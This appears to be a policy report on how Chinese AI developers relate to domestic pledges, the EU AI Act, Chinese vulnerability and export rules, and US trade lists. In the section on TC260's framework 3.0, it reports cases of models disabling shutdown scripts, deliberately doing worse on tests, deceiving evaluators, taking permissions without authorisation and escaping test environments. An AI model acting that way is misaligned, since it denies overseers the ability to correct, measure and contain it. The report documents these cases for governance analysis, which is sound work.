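By November the companies also knew that binding rules were coming. In late July, China's standards administration had approved work on a mandatory national standard for the security of agent applications, according to the weekly digest *网信产业动态周报* (2026). A few days later, a spokesman for the NDRC, the economic planning agency, said the government would speed up work on an AI law. In 2019 the industry pledge came well before the regulation. With agents, the state started work on its standard between the two pledges, so companies that signed in November were partly preparing for the coming rules.

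### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

The state also issues safety guidance that no company signs. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. The committee worked with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covers extreme risks much more extensively than the AIIA Commitments. It warns that models may acquire permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. It describes reported cases in which models disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately did worse on tests, or broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems. The preface also raises the possibility that self-improving AI could develop faster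 than people can predict or control.

It acknowledges that users can remove or weaken an open-source model's safety features, and that the developer can't send a correction to every copy. China is especially strong in open-source models. The AIIA Commitments ask only for appropriate precautions with open-source releases, without explaining why they are needed.

The framework isn't mandatory. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that it "serves as a benchmark" and that regulators may follow it when they oversee AI products. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) contains excerpts from the interview. If Wen is right, a developer could feel more pressure from this unsigned document than from a pledge it has signed, because the CAC guided the work on the framework and decides whether the developer's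 chatbot can launch.

The framework weakens the argument that Chinese companies avoid the Seoul Commitments because Beijing considers their subject improper. By September 2026, guidance drawn up under the CAC openly discussed loss of control and catastrophic risk. A company that published its own policy on these risks would be following the official line. Officials could still object to a company making such promises to a foreign government.

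### Preparation or replacement

Domestic pledges might prepare companies to sign international ones. They might also substitute for international pledges, by letting companies show that they care about safety while keeping the commitments under a Chinese ministry's supervision.

According to Singer, China often launches a domestic version of an idea, in the party's own language, before accepting the international version. For example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. Chinese officials need to be able to trace an idea to Chinese roots before it seems legitimate at home. On this view, the AIIA Commitments made it politically easier for companies to sign the Seoul text.

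MiniMax and 01.AI fit this account. They signed at home in December 2024, and two months later MLex reported that they had been added to the Seoul list. But Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments first, and the other fourteen original AIIA signatories have not signed them. The Bletchley example concerns a government, which moved from its own initiative to the international text in two weeks. Companies that were waiting only for domestic cover have had two years to sign.

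The record since February 2025 fits somewhat better with the view that domestic pledges are replacing international ones. In that time, Chinese companies have disclosed their practices under the AIIA pledge and signed two pacts on agents at home, but none is known to have signed a new international safety pledge. Companies can also show the AIIA pledge, which has an English version, to foreign customers who ask about safety. Framework 3.0's statement of principles points international cooperation towards WAICO, the Shanghai-based organisation that China and its partners founded in July 2026.

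There is no evidence that anyone designed the domestic pledges to replace international ones. No known instruction requires companies to sign only at home, and three companies have signed both the AIIA and Seoul pledges. CAICT's report describes the two pledges in the same paragraph and doesn't present them as rivals. Some companies may sign only at home for convenience, because once they have made safety promises to a Chinese ministry's institute, they gain less from repeating them to the British government.

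Replacing the Seoul Commitments with domestic pledges would not necessarily make the promises weaker in practice. The British government can do little to a Chinese company that ignores the Seoul Commitments. CAICT has the backing of a ministry when it asks a company for evidence, and a regulator can later make the same promise compulsory. But so far the pledge that CAICT supervises doesn't specify a point at which a company must stop, and CAICT has published few details that would let outsiders judge the results.

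The domestic pledges don't show whether the Seoul text's strict terms or its foreign sponsors kept companies away. The New Delhi commitments are only a weak test because they were mild as well as foreign. A strict domestic pledge would be a better test. If CAICT added a promise to withhold dangerous models and Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek signed it, the similar promise in the Seoul text could no longer explain why they didn't sign that text.

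## The EU code of practice, a pledge backed by law

Unlike the Seoul Commitments, the EU Code of Practice is backed by law. Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must obey the AI Act, whether or not it signs the code. The European Commission's list of signatories includes no Chinese company, although MiniMax has stated in an official form that it has signed.

### What signing changes

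The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 of the Act, which applies to all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55, which applies only to providers of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other means. *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) said that the Commission's enforcement would focus on whether signatories kept to the code.

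To join, someone with authority to bind the company signs a form and emails it to Brussels. A company may opt out of a chapter, but it then loses the benefits of signing for that chapter, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

Companies that don't sign still have to measure themselves against the code. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, expects a provider to have signed or to comply with the three chapters in another way. This is the interpretation of Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

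### When the Act covers a Chinese model

The Act applies to any provider that supplies a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *Deciphering the EU AI Act*. The supply must be part of a commercial activity, but it can be free of charge. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company places a model on the market when it first offers the model there through an app, a programming interface or a public repository. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that the Act may also cover models that a company never releases publicly.

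A developer can try to avoid these duties by clearly excluding the EU from its licence, as Tencent did with its Hunyuan-Large model in 2024. Under the guidelines, a company that builds such a model into a product for the EU market takes on the provider's duties.

The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters the model uses at a time and by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

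6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is about a third of the threshold. *欧盟的“有条件需要”*, a Chinese legal commentary by 张颖 (2026), equates the threshold with roughly 70 billion parameters, but the legal test is computing power. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total and is still well below the threshold.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that its model will meet it, but may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing, based on criteria such as its parameters, training data and number of registered users, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. This power matters for Chinese developers because some have built very capable models with relatively little computing.

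### What open-source developers still owe

Publishing a model's weights exempts its developer from some duties, but only if the licence lets people use, change and share the model freely. A licence that forbids commercial use doesn't qualify. The developer must also publish information about the model's architecture and use.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
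|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy on EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Risk testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

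The representative is a person or firm in the EU with a written mandate from the provider. It checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If it believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. MiniMax has appointed Prighter, Mätzler's firm.

### What the safety chapter requires

A company that signs the safety chapter writes a safety framework and assesses each covered model for four listed risks:

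- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

It must also look for other systemic risks. The Commission includes threats to fundamental rights among these, according to ChinaTechNews' *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026). DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 covers mostly the same risks as the four listed.

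As under the Seoul Commitments, the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and promises not to go ahead with a model that fails them. But the code adds outside checks. The company gives the AI Office its framework and a report on each model, and it must normally use independent evaluators. It also reports serious incidents by fixed deadlines, the shortest of which is two days, for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

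For a Chinese company, the largest difference is that the Seoul text lets signatories share sensitive details with their home government, whereas the code requires them to give those details to EU regulators. That could conflict with Chinese limits on giving information to foreign regulators. Refusing to sign doesn't remove the problem, because Article 55 still requires the company to test its model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, and the AI Office can demand evidence.

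### Dates after the 2026 amendments

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. This later deadline applies to DeepSeek's V3 and R1, but not to V4.

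The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed many of the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law firm Cooley says it did not change the dates for general-purpose models or the AI Office's enforcement powers.

### Who has signed

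On 9 September 2026, the Commission's page listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It listed xAI as having signed only the safety chapter. None of the nine main Chinese developers appeared on the page.

Many other companies are also missing from the EU list. Only nine of the twenty Seoul signatories are on it, counting xAI, and all nine are North American or European. The other eleven are four American companies, three Chinese, two South Korean and two Emirati. The absence of Chinese developers is no more notable than that of South Korean ones.

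Meta refused to sign any of the code in 2025, calling it too restrictive and saying it set Europe "down the wrong path". xAI criticized the chapters it didn't sign for "overreach", TechInformed reported. The American government also objected, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). A company can therefore decline to sign because it dislikes the terms, and governments other than China's can oppose the code.

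It is unclear whether MiniMax has signed the code. The Act's official template for summarising training data includes a question on whether the provider has signed, and MiniMax ticked "Yes" in its *M3-the Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), last updated on 22 July. Seven weeks later, the Commission's list included neither MiniMax nor Nanonoble Pte. Ltd., the provider named on the form. The signature could have been awaiting confirmation, as the Commission warns that some signatories may not appear immediately, or MiniMax could have ticked the wrong box. If it did sign, it would be the first Chinese developer known to have joined the code.

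### What Chinese companies have said and done

As far as is known, none of the nine developers has publicly explained why it hasn't signed, and no Chinese ministry has told companies not to. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported the start of enforcement without criticism.

In a Chinese commentary on a separate EU code for labelling AI-generated content, 张颖 offers a possible reason. About 190 organisations had signed that code by early August 2026, and Lenovo was the only Chinese-funded one 张颖 could name. 张颖 argues that Chinese developers who sign and promote their open models in Europe may prompt Beijing to restrict the export of advanced weights, while those who don't sign face closer scrutiny from the EU. The argument is plausible, but 张颖 cites no company or official.

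Chinese companies' conduct under the binding rules is better documented. On 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, researchers at the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin could find a training-data summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By 2 December, their tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, also listed summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance.

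Pressure from Brussels may have helped. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission had contacted developers that hadn't published the training-data form or had ignored informal questions about copyright. More than thirty companies received copyright requests, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, but Virkkunen didn't name them. DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance may have been among them. The three companies may also have published their summaries earlier, since AIAL found the summaries very hard to locate.

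Companies outside China were often late too. In March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published proper summaries either, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press. In December, AIAL's tracker still listed 46 models with missing summaries, none of them Chinese. But the tracker didn't cover any models from Alibaba, Moonshot or Zhipu, so it doesn't show whether those companies had published theirs.

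The quality of the Chinese summaries varies. AIAL gave MiniMax's M3 a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness, slightly better than the grades for several OpenAI and Anthropic models. DeepSeek-V4 got a D+ for both, near the bottom of the table.

MiniMax says in its *Terms & Policy* that it publishes its summary to support customers who want to deploy its models in the EU. This fits the commercial explanation for its Seoul signature. By publishing these summaries, at least four Chinese developers have made disclosures required by a foreign law, without any publicly known objection from Beijing. But a vague description of training data reveals little. Chinese officials might react differently if a company gave the AI Office detailed results on cyberattacks or biological weapons.

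### A worked example: open weights from Hangzhou

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou publishes a new model on Hugging Face in January 2027 under a permissive licence, and people in France and Germany download it. The company has no European office. It charges nothing for the weights but sells online access to the same model. The model uses 60 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 40 trillion tokens, so its training took about 1.4 × 10^25 operations.

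The company has placed a model presumed to pose systemic risk on the EU market, so the open-source exemptions don't apply. It must notify the Commission, appoint a representative, prepare the documentation and training-data summary, adopt a copyright policy and meet the Article 55 safety duties. If the model had half as many active parameters and half as much training data, its training would have taken about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. The company would then need only the copyright policy and the training-data summary, unless the Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk.

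If the company did nothing, the AI Office would probably begin by asking for information. If the company ignored a formal demand, the Commission could fine it. The AI Office could also evaluate the model, which would be easier than usual because it could download the weights. It could then order the company to comply or reduce the risks. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Articles 91 to 93 of the Act grant these powers, and Article 101 grants the power to fine.

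In September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €100 million up to €15 million, or 15 percent of its turnover.

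Collecting a fine from a company with no assets in Europe would be difficult, and no order can retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. The AI Office would have no representative in Europe to contact, since the company had also ignored its duty to appoint one. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026), an article on the company's dealings with data protection authorities, calls the similar requirement in EU privacy law an important enforcement lever. Italy's ban on DeepSeek under that law was still in force after a year, but it concerned the chatbot's handling of personal data and didn't stop people from running downloaded copies of the model.

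The AI Office would have more influence over the company's online service and its European customers. EU agencies are testing Chinese open-weight models on secure infrastructure, according to *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026). A public body or large company might refuse to use a model whose developer was openly breaking EU law.

The Commission is not publicly known to have taken any of the later steps against a Chinese developer. The companies it has publicly questioned about safety incidents are OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Critics had already complained in October about the pace and resourcing of enforcement. A small Chinese laboratory with no European revenue might reasonably expect the AI Office to leave it alone. Alibaba would be taking a bigger risk because it sells cloud services in Europe and Siemens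 is building Qwen models into its industrial software.

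## Laws and security rules that limit what a signatory can do

A Chinese company can keep its Seoul promises on outside evaluation and information sharing without involving any foreigners. It could have CAICT test a model, send the full results to MIIT and publish a summary. The legal limits apply when the tester or the recipient is abroad. The Seoul text doesn't require a company to involve a foreign tester or recipient, but foreign governments probably want that kind of cooperation most from a Chinese signatory, because they learn little from tests they can't see.

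Chinese law restricts what a company may send out of the country, and American law restricts what others may send to certain Chinese companies.

### Rules on software vulnerabilities

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to break into or disable a system. AI models have become good at finding such flaws, so a developer that tests its model for dangerous hacking ability may discover real ones that nobody knew about.

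China's rules on handling security vulnerabilities in network products took effect on 1 September 2021, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*. The law firm Han Kun explains that they cover makers of hardware and software, network operators, and anyone who looks for, collects or publishes vulnerabilities. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has overall supervision. Garrigues, a Spanish law firm, says that "network operator" covers most companies that run their own computer networks, so an AI developer could hardly argue that the rules don't apply to it.

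Vendors must report vulnerabilities to MIIT within two days, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. Researchers may not publish a flaw before the vendor has had a reasonable chance to fix it, unless MIIT agrees, and they may not publish tools for exploiting it. Article 9 of the rules forbids giving details to "overseas organizations or individuals other than network product providers". This ban covers foreign AI safety institutes because they don't make the affected product, and Article 9 doesn't provide for a permit to share details with them.

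Reporting a vulnerability to the product's maker remains legal even if the maker is foreign. Article 6 encourages such reports, according to HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*.

A company can still get into trouble for telling only the maker about a flaw. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging tool, to the American foundation that maintains it. Chinese media reported the next month that MIIT had suspended the business from a cybersecurity partnership for six months because it hadn't also promptly told the ministry. The two-day duty didn't clearly apply to Alibaba, since it didn't make Log4j, but officials apparently expected to be told anyway.

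### Data security and state secrets

The Data Security Law of 2021 classifies data by how much harm a leak would do. The strictest category is "core data", which concerns national security and the foundations of the economy. Below it is "important data", which a company may send abroad only after a security assessment by the CAC. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe this classification as part of a wider system that includes the Cybersecurity Law and the vulnerability rules.

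The CAC relaxed the data export rules in March 2024. A company no longer has to treat data as "important data" unless the authorities have told it to or published a notice covering that data. Data from academic cooperation can leave China without an assessment if it contains no personal or important data. A table of benchmark scores would normally qualify.

Records of how people use a chatbot are harder to share because they contain personal information. The company may need a standard contract with the recipient or a CAC assessment, depending on how many people the records cover and how sensitive they are. The *Regulation on Network Data Security Management* (translated by AppInChina) also requires a company that passes on personal or important data to specify in a contract what the recipient may do with it.

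The Data Security Law separately bars anyone from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities, and fines for serious violations reach 5 million yuan. The UK's AI Security Institute researches and tests models but has no power to punish anyone, so this rule probably doesn't cover it. The EU's AI Office can investigate companies and is part of the body that fines them, so a cautious lawyer might seek approval before sending it data from China.

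The State Secrets Law, which China last revised in 2024, covers undisclosed matters of national security and interest, including some in science and technology. State bodies decide what is secret. A private developer would most likely hold such secrets through work for the government or the armed forces. It would need approval from the responsible central or provincial department to give a secret to a foreign partner, and doing so unlawfully can bring a long prison sentence.

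The secrecy law doesn't cover unclassified information, but a company can't always tell what officials would classify. For example, a test might show that a model can break into software that Chinese power stations use. Officials may see this result as revealing a national weakness, even if the developer considers it a safety finding. The people who send it abroad could be prosecuted if they guess wrong, so they have a strong reason to ask officials first or send nothing.

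### The October 2026 export proposal

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The draft would ban the export of 14 and require licences for the other 26. The commerce ministry's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (MOFCOM, 2026), invited comments until 15 November.

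The proposed AI export bans cover large models trained on China's core data, technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026).

The licence requirement would apply to the largest and best models. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which quotes the draft's annex, gives three tests, any one of which is enough:

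- training that used at least 10^26 operations
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export

The computing threshold is ten times the one in the EU's AI Act and about thirty times the earlier estimate of what DeepSeek-V3 needed. But the ranking test could cover an efficient model that falls far below that threshold. It could also cover a model one month and stop covering it the next, after competitors overtake it. The models that rank this high are largely the ones that meet the Seoul definition of frontier AI. If the draft becomes law, the same model will therefore often trigger both a Chinese signatory's duties under the pledge and the need for an export licence.

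A licence is needed only when restricted technology moves from China to another country, a commerce ministry spokesperson told Xinhua. Letting foreigners use a model through a programming interface (API), which sends their requests to the company's servers, doesn't count. The way in which a foreign institute tests a model would thus decide whether the company needs permission:

| How the institute or other foreigners get access | Treatment under the draft |
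|---|---|
| Through an API, website, app or online software service | Outside the model export controls |
| Using technology that is already public, such as published weights | Outside the controls |
| The company publishes a restricted model's weights | Automatic licence |
| The company runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence may be available |
| Joint research using foreign resources, or work on international standards | Automatic licence |
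| The institute runs unpublished weights of a restricted model on its own computers | Licence, unless one of the easier routes applies |

The ministry said the automatic licences let companies export almost as soon as they file. It also promised more help for technology exports between members of WAICO, the Shanghai-based organisation, when the exports are for training, technology sharing or joint rule-making.

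These exceptions allow a good deal of outside testing. Institutes can already test Chinese open-weight models without the developer's help, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. It is harder to test a leading model before release, when a warning could still change the company's plans. An institute could measure what the model can do through an API, but researchers would need the weights to examine its internal workings. A joint safety project might qualify for an automatic licence as joint research, but the ministry's explanation doesn't mention safety testing.

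Obtaining an ordinary licence would be slow. Under China's existing technology trade regulations, an exporter must first apply for a letter of intent, and the authorities have 30 working days to decide. The exporter may hold substantive negotiations with the foreign side only after receiving the letter. Once the parties have signed a contract, the exporter applies for the licence, which can take another 15 working days. A developer wanting to hand over restricted weights would therefore need official consent before settling the terms of the test.

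One part of the proposal took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign party take control of the company that owns it. They tell the ministry who will receive the technology, in which country and for what purpose. Registration gives officials advance notice, though Token Runner notes that it isn't a licence.

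MiniMax, which signed the Seoul commitments, registered within a week. On 23 October it told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had completed the Commerce Ministry's technology-export registration for open-sourcing some recent and forthcoming models and licensing them abroad, according to Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). The new registration requirement evidently didn't stop MiniMax from sharing models with foreigners.

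The ministries published this proposal, but the discussions behind it are known mainly from press reports. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), Reuters reported in July that officials had talked to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, even unreleased ones. In June, the US Commerce Department had placed controls on Anthropic's latest models because of their hacking abilities, then lifted the controls. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) described the Chinese idea as mirroring that move.

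### A worked example: a flaw found in Beijing

Suppose a Beijing developer that has signed the Seoul Commitments is testing an unreleased model, and the model finds an unknown flaw in a file-compression library. Volunteers in Germany maintain the library, and software around the world uses it. The company thinks the model is close to its threshold for dangerous hacking ability and wants to warn the AI Security Institute in London.

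1. **Establish whose product has the flaw.** The Germans make the library, so the two-day duty to report to MIIT doesn't clearly apply. If the developer's own app contains the library, however, the developer is also the vendor of a flawed product and should assume that it has two days.
2. **Tell the maintainers.** The ban on informing foreigners exempts the product's provider, so the company can send the Germans the full details.
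3. **Tell MIIT.** After what happened to Alibaba, a careful company would do this at the same time, whether or not the rules strictly required it.
4. **Keep the details from the institute.** Article 9 is mainly about publishing flaws, so a lawyer could argue that a private message falls outside it. But its wording on foreign recipients is broad, and few companies would want to be the test case.
5. **Describe the model's ability.** The company could say that its model found a serious flaw in widely used software and that it is delaying the release. It should leave out anything that would help someone locate the flaw. If the flaw affects Chinese government systems, the company should also check the secrecy and data rules before sending even this.
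6. **Offer access to the model.** The institute could test the model through an API without an export licence. Sending it the company's method for finding flaws is another matter, because AI-assisted vulnerability discovery is on the draft's restricted list. A company that licensed the method to the institute would have to register first, and would later need a licence if the draft is adopted.
7. **Send the rest after the fix.** Once the maintainers have repaired the library and published the flaw, the details are no longer secret and the company can discuss them. It still shouldn't supply a working attack program.

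Security researchers often give a maintainer 90 days to fix a flaw. On that schedule, the institute could hear about the model's ability on the first day and learn the technical details roughly three months later. The first message matters more for judging whether the model is dangerous.

In the sixth step, an institute testing the model through the API might get it to find the same flaw, and the answer would come from the company's servers in China. The 2021 rules predate models that can do this, and it is unclear whether this would count as the company giving the flaw to a foreigner. The company could reduce the risk by limiting the institute's tests to software with known flaws, or by delaying the tests until the fix is released.

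### Zhipu's place on the Entity List

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu and several of its subsidiaries to the Entity List. It accused Zhipu of helping to modernise China's military through advanced AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business.

The listing requires a licence to send Zhipu anything covered by US export rules, and the department refuses applications by default. The rules cover American chips and software, some foreign products made with American technology, and unpublished technical information.

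Under the listing, Americans may still download Zhipu's models, buy its services, attend meetings with its staff and sign the same pledge. They may also give it published research and public code, which the export rules don't cover. The listing therefore doesn't stop Zhipu from keeping its Seoul promises.

Outside testing may require an export licence, depending on what the testers share. If Zhipu hired an American non-profit to test a new GLM model, the testers could use the model through an API and publish a report without exporting anything to Zhipu. They might need a licence if they privately sent Zhipu unpublished test software or detailed instructions for fixing the weaknesses they had found. A British institute might also need one if its methods contained American technology. A small organisation might decline the work to avoid the legal bill.

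### Other American lists

In 2019, before it listed Zhipu, Commerce listed the Chinese AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, citing their alleged role in surveillance and repression in Xinjiang.

The Pentagon keeps a separate list of companies that it believes support China's armed forces. It added Tencent in January 2025, and Alibaba and Baidu on 8 June 2026, according to CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises companies on trade controls. The list restricts the Pentagon's purchases and doesn't ban exports, but it makes American partners wary. China's foreign ministry called the list discriminatory. Two weeks later, Beijing banned exports of goods with military uses to ten American companies.

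At least four of the nine main Chinese developers are on an American list: Zhipu, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. The listings don't explain which companies signed the Seoul Commitments, because Zhipu signed before it was listed, and Alibaba and Baidu had two years to sign before they were listed.

Universities face limits too. The Pentagon has a "1286 list" of foreign institutions whose research ties it considers risky. In August 2026 it told 30 American universities to audit their work with organisations on that list, according to a Shenzhen government trade bulletin. Much of the contact between American and Chinese safety researchers happens through universities, so such audits could discourage even legal contact.

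Washington may not keep tightening its technology controls. An earlier issue of the Shenzhen bulletin reported that in June 2026 Washington held off adding more than a hundred Chinese companies to the Entity List. In December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) described a choice between bargaining with China over technology controls and strictly enforcing the controls on chips and computing power, but described a middle course as more likely.

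### Who may join industry bodies

The Frontier Model Forum is the main body in which leading developers exchange safety information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Its published membership criteria are developing and deploying frontier models, showing a commitment to safety and contributing to joint work. They don't exclude companies from any country, but no Chinese company is known to have joined.

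A Chinese company would have trouble exchanging information with the forum's other members. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If Zhipu joined, American members might need export licences before sending it unpublished technical details. Any Chinese member would have to withhold undisclosed software flaws from the others, unless the flaw was in the recipient's own product.

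Commercial distrust would also make American developers reluctant to explain their models' weaknesses to Chinese companies that they suspect of copying those models. A US cybersecurity advisory has accused Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a competitor's model. China's commerce ministry replied that the charge had no basis in fact or law and that distillation was a neutral technique, as translated in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*.

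Bodies that publish their work have found it easier to include Chinese companies. MLCommons, a US-based group that produces public tests of AI speed and safety, had an Alibaba representative on its founding board in 2020. Its members mainly develop benchmarks that anyone can use, so admitting a Chinese company carries less risk.

### The case for the limits, and the reply

Supporters of these limits argue that safety information can also do harm. An attacker can use the same list of prompts that a developer needs to repair a model's safeguards. American chips that run safety tests can also train a military model. China's commerce ministry defended its draft on similar grounds, warning that AI-generated malicious code could be used against critical infrastructure and that non-state groups might obtain it.

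American companies also have reason to fear that what they tell a Chinese partner will reach the Chinese state. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traces how vulnerability reports sent to MIIT can reach bodies connected to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. A Chinese company might have no lawful way to keep a partner's information confidential.

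Critics reply that the limits shut out the companies whose cooperation safety advocates want. Zhipu's listing had nothing to do with the Seoul pledge, but other Chinese companies could conclude that signing earns them no protection. Isolating these companies also doesn't keep Chinese models out of the United States, so flaws in those models affect Americans too. Nearly 200 American start-ups have urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open-source models, according to a Chinese statement translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

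The United States has made an exception to its Entity List restrictions before, for standards work involving the telecoms company Huawei. After it put Huawei on the list in 2019, American engineers were unsure what they could legally say in standards meetings that Huawei also attended, and some held back. Officials worried that the United States was losing influence over the standards. In 2020 the Commerce Department allowed companies to share certain technology with Huawei for standards work, and in 2022 it extended the exception to other listed companies. A similar exception for safety testing could let an American evaluator send Zhipu its findings while the ban on chips stayed in place.

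The security argument is convincing for unpublished weights, working attack programs and details of unrepaired flaws. It is much weaker for descriptions of how a company tests its models, descriptions of the risks it will not accept and general summaries of its test results. The Seoul Commitments mainly call for this second kind of disclosure, which a Chinese signatory can ordinarily make without breaking any of these laws.

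## Whether Chinese companies have done what they promised

The Seoul Commitments set a deadline only for publishing a safety framework, which Chinese law does not prevent companies from doing. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI appear to have missed it. DeepSeek, which never signed, published a policy in December 2026 that covers much of what the three signatories' frameworks should have contained.

### The missing frameworks

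Signatories had until the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Zhipu had almost nine months to prepare. The British government added MiniMax and 01.AI to its list only three days before the summit, though they may have agreed to join earlier.

By December 2025, METR had found frameworks from twelve companies, but none from these three. It could have missed a document published only in Chinese. Any of the three may also have published a framework since then, though it would probably be at least ten months late.

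Five of the other seventeen signatories were also missing from METR's list. If the eight missing companies had been picked at random from the twenty signatories, there would have been only about a 5% chance that they included all three Chinese companies. Something about the Chinese companies probably made them less likely to publish a framework, but it need not have been the Chinese government. They had joined late or were young firms with small policy teams, and few foreign journalists were asking them for a framework. Small size alone is a poor excuse, though, because Magic, an American start-up, published one.

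Among the non-Chinese companies, Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks before the Seoul summit, while Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the last days before the Paris deadline. xAI produced a draft on 10 February and promised a final version within three months, but did not finish it until August. Mistral AI, which was not on METR's list, has since taken on a similar duty by signing the EU code.

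01.AI has the best defence of the three Chinese companies, because it had already given up on the largest models when its name appeared on the list. Zhipu and MiniMax can less easily claim to have no frontier model, because both advertise their models as among the best in the world, even though these trail the leading American ones.

### What Zhipu and MiniMax did without one

A signatory can keep some of its other promises without a framework. Zhipu released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in August 2026, which the newsletter AI Safety in China covered in September. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) also described a billion-dollar bet by the company on interpretability, research into how models work internally. Releasing a model in stages gives its developer time to find problems before everyone has access, which matters most for open weights. But Zhipu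 had no framework on METR's list, so outsiders had no published threshold to judge the release against.

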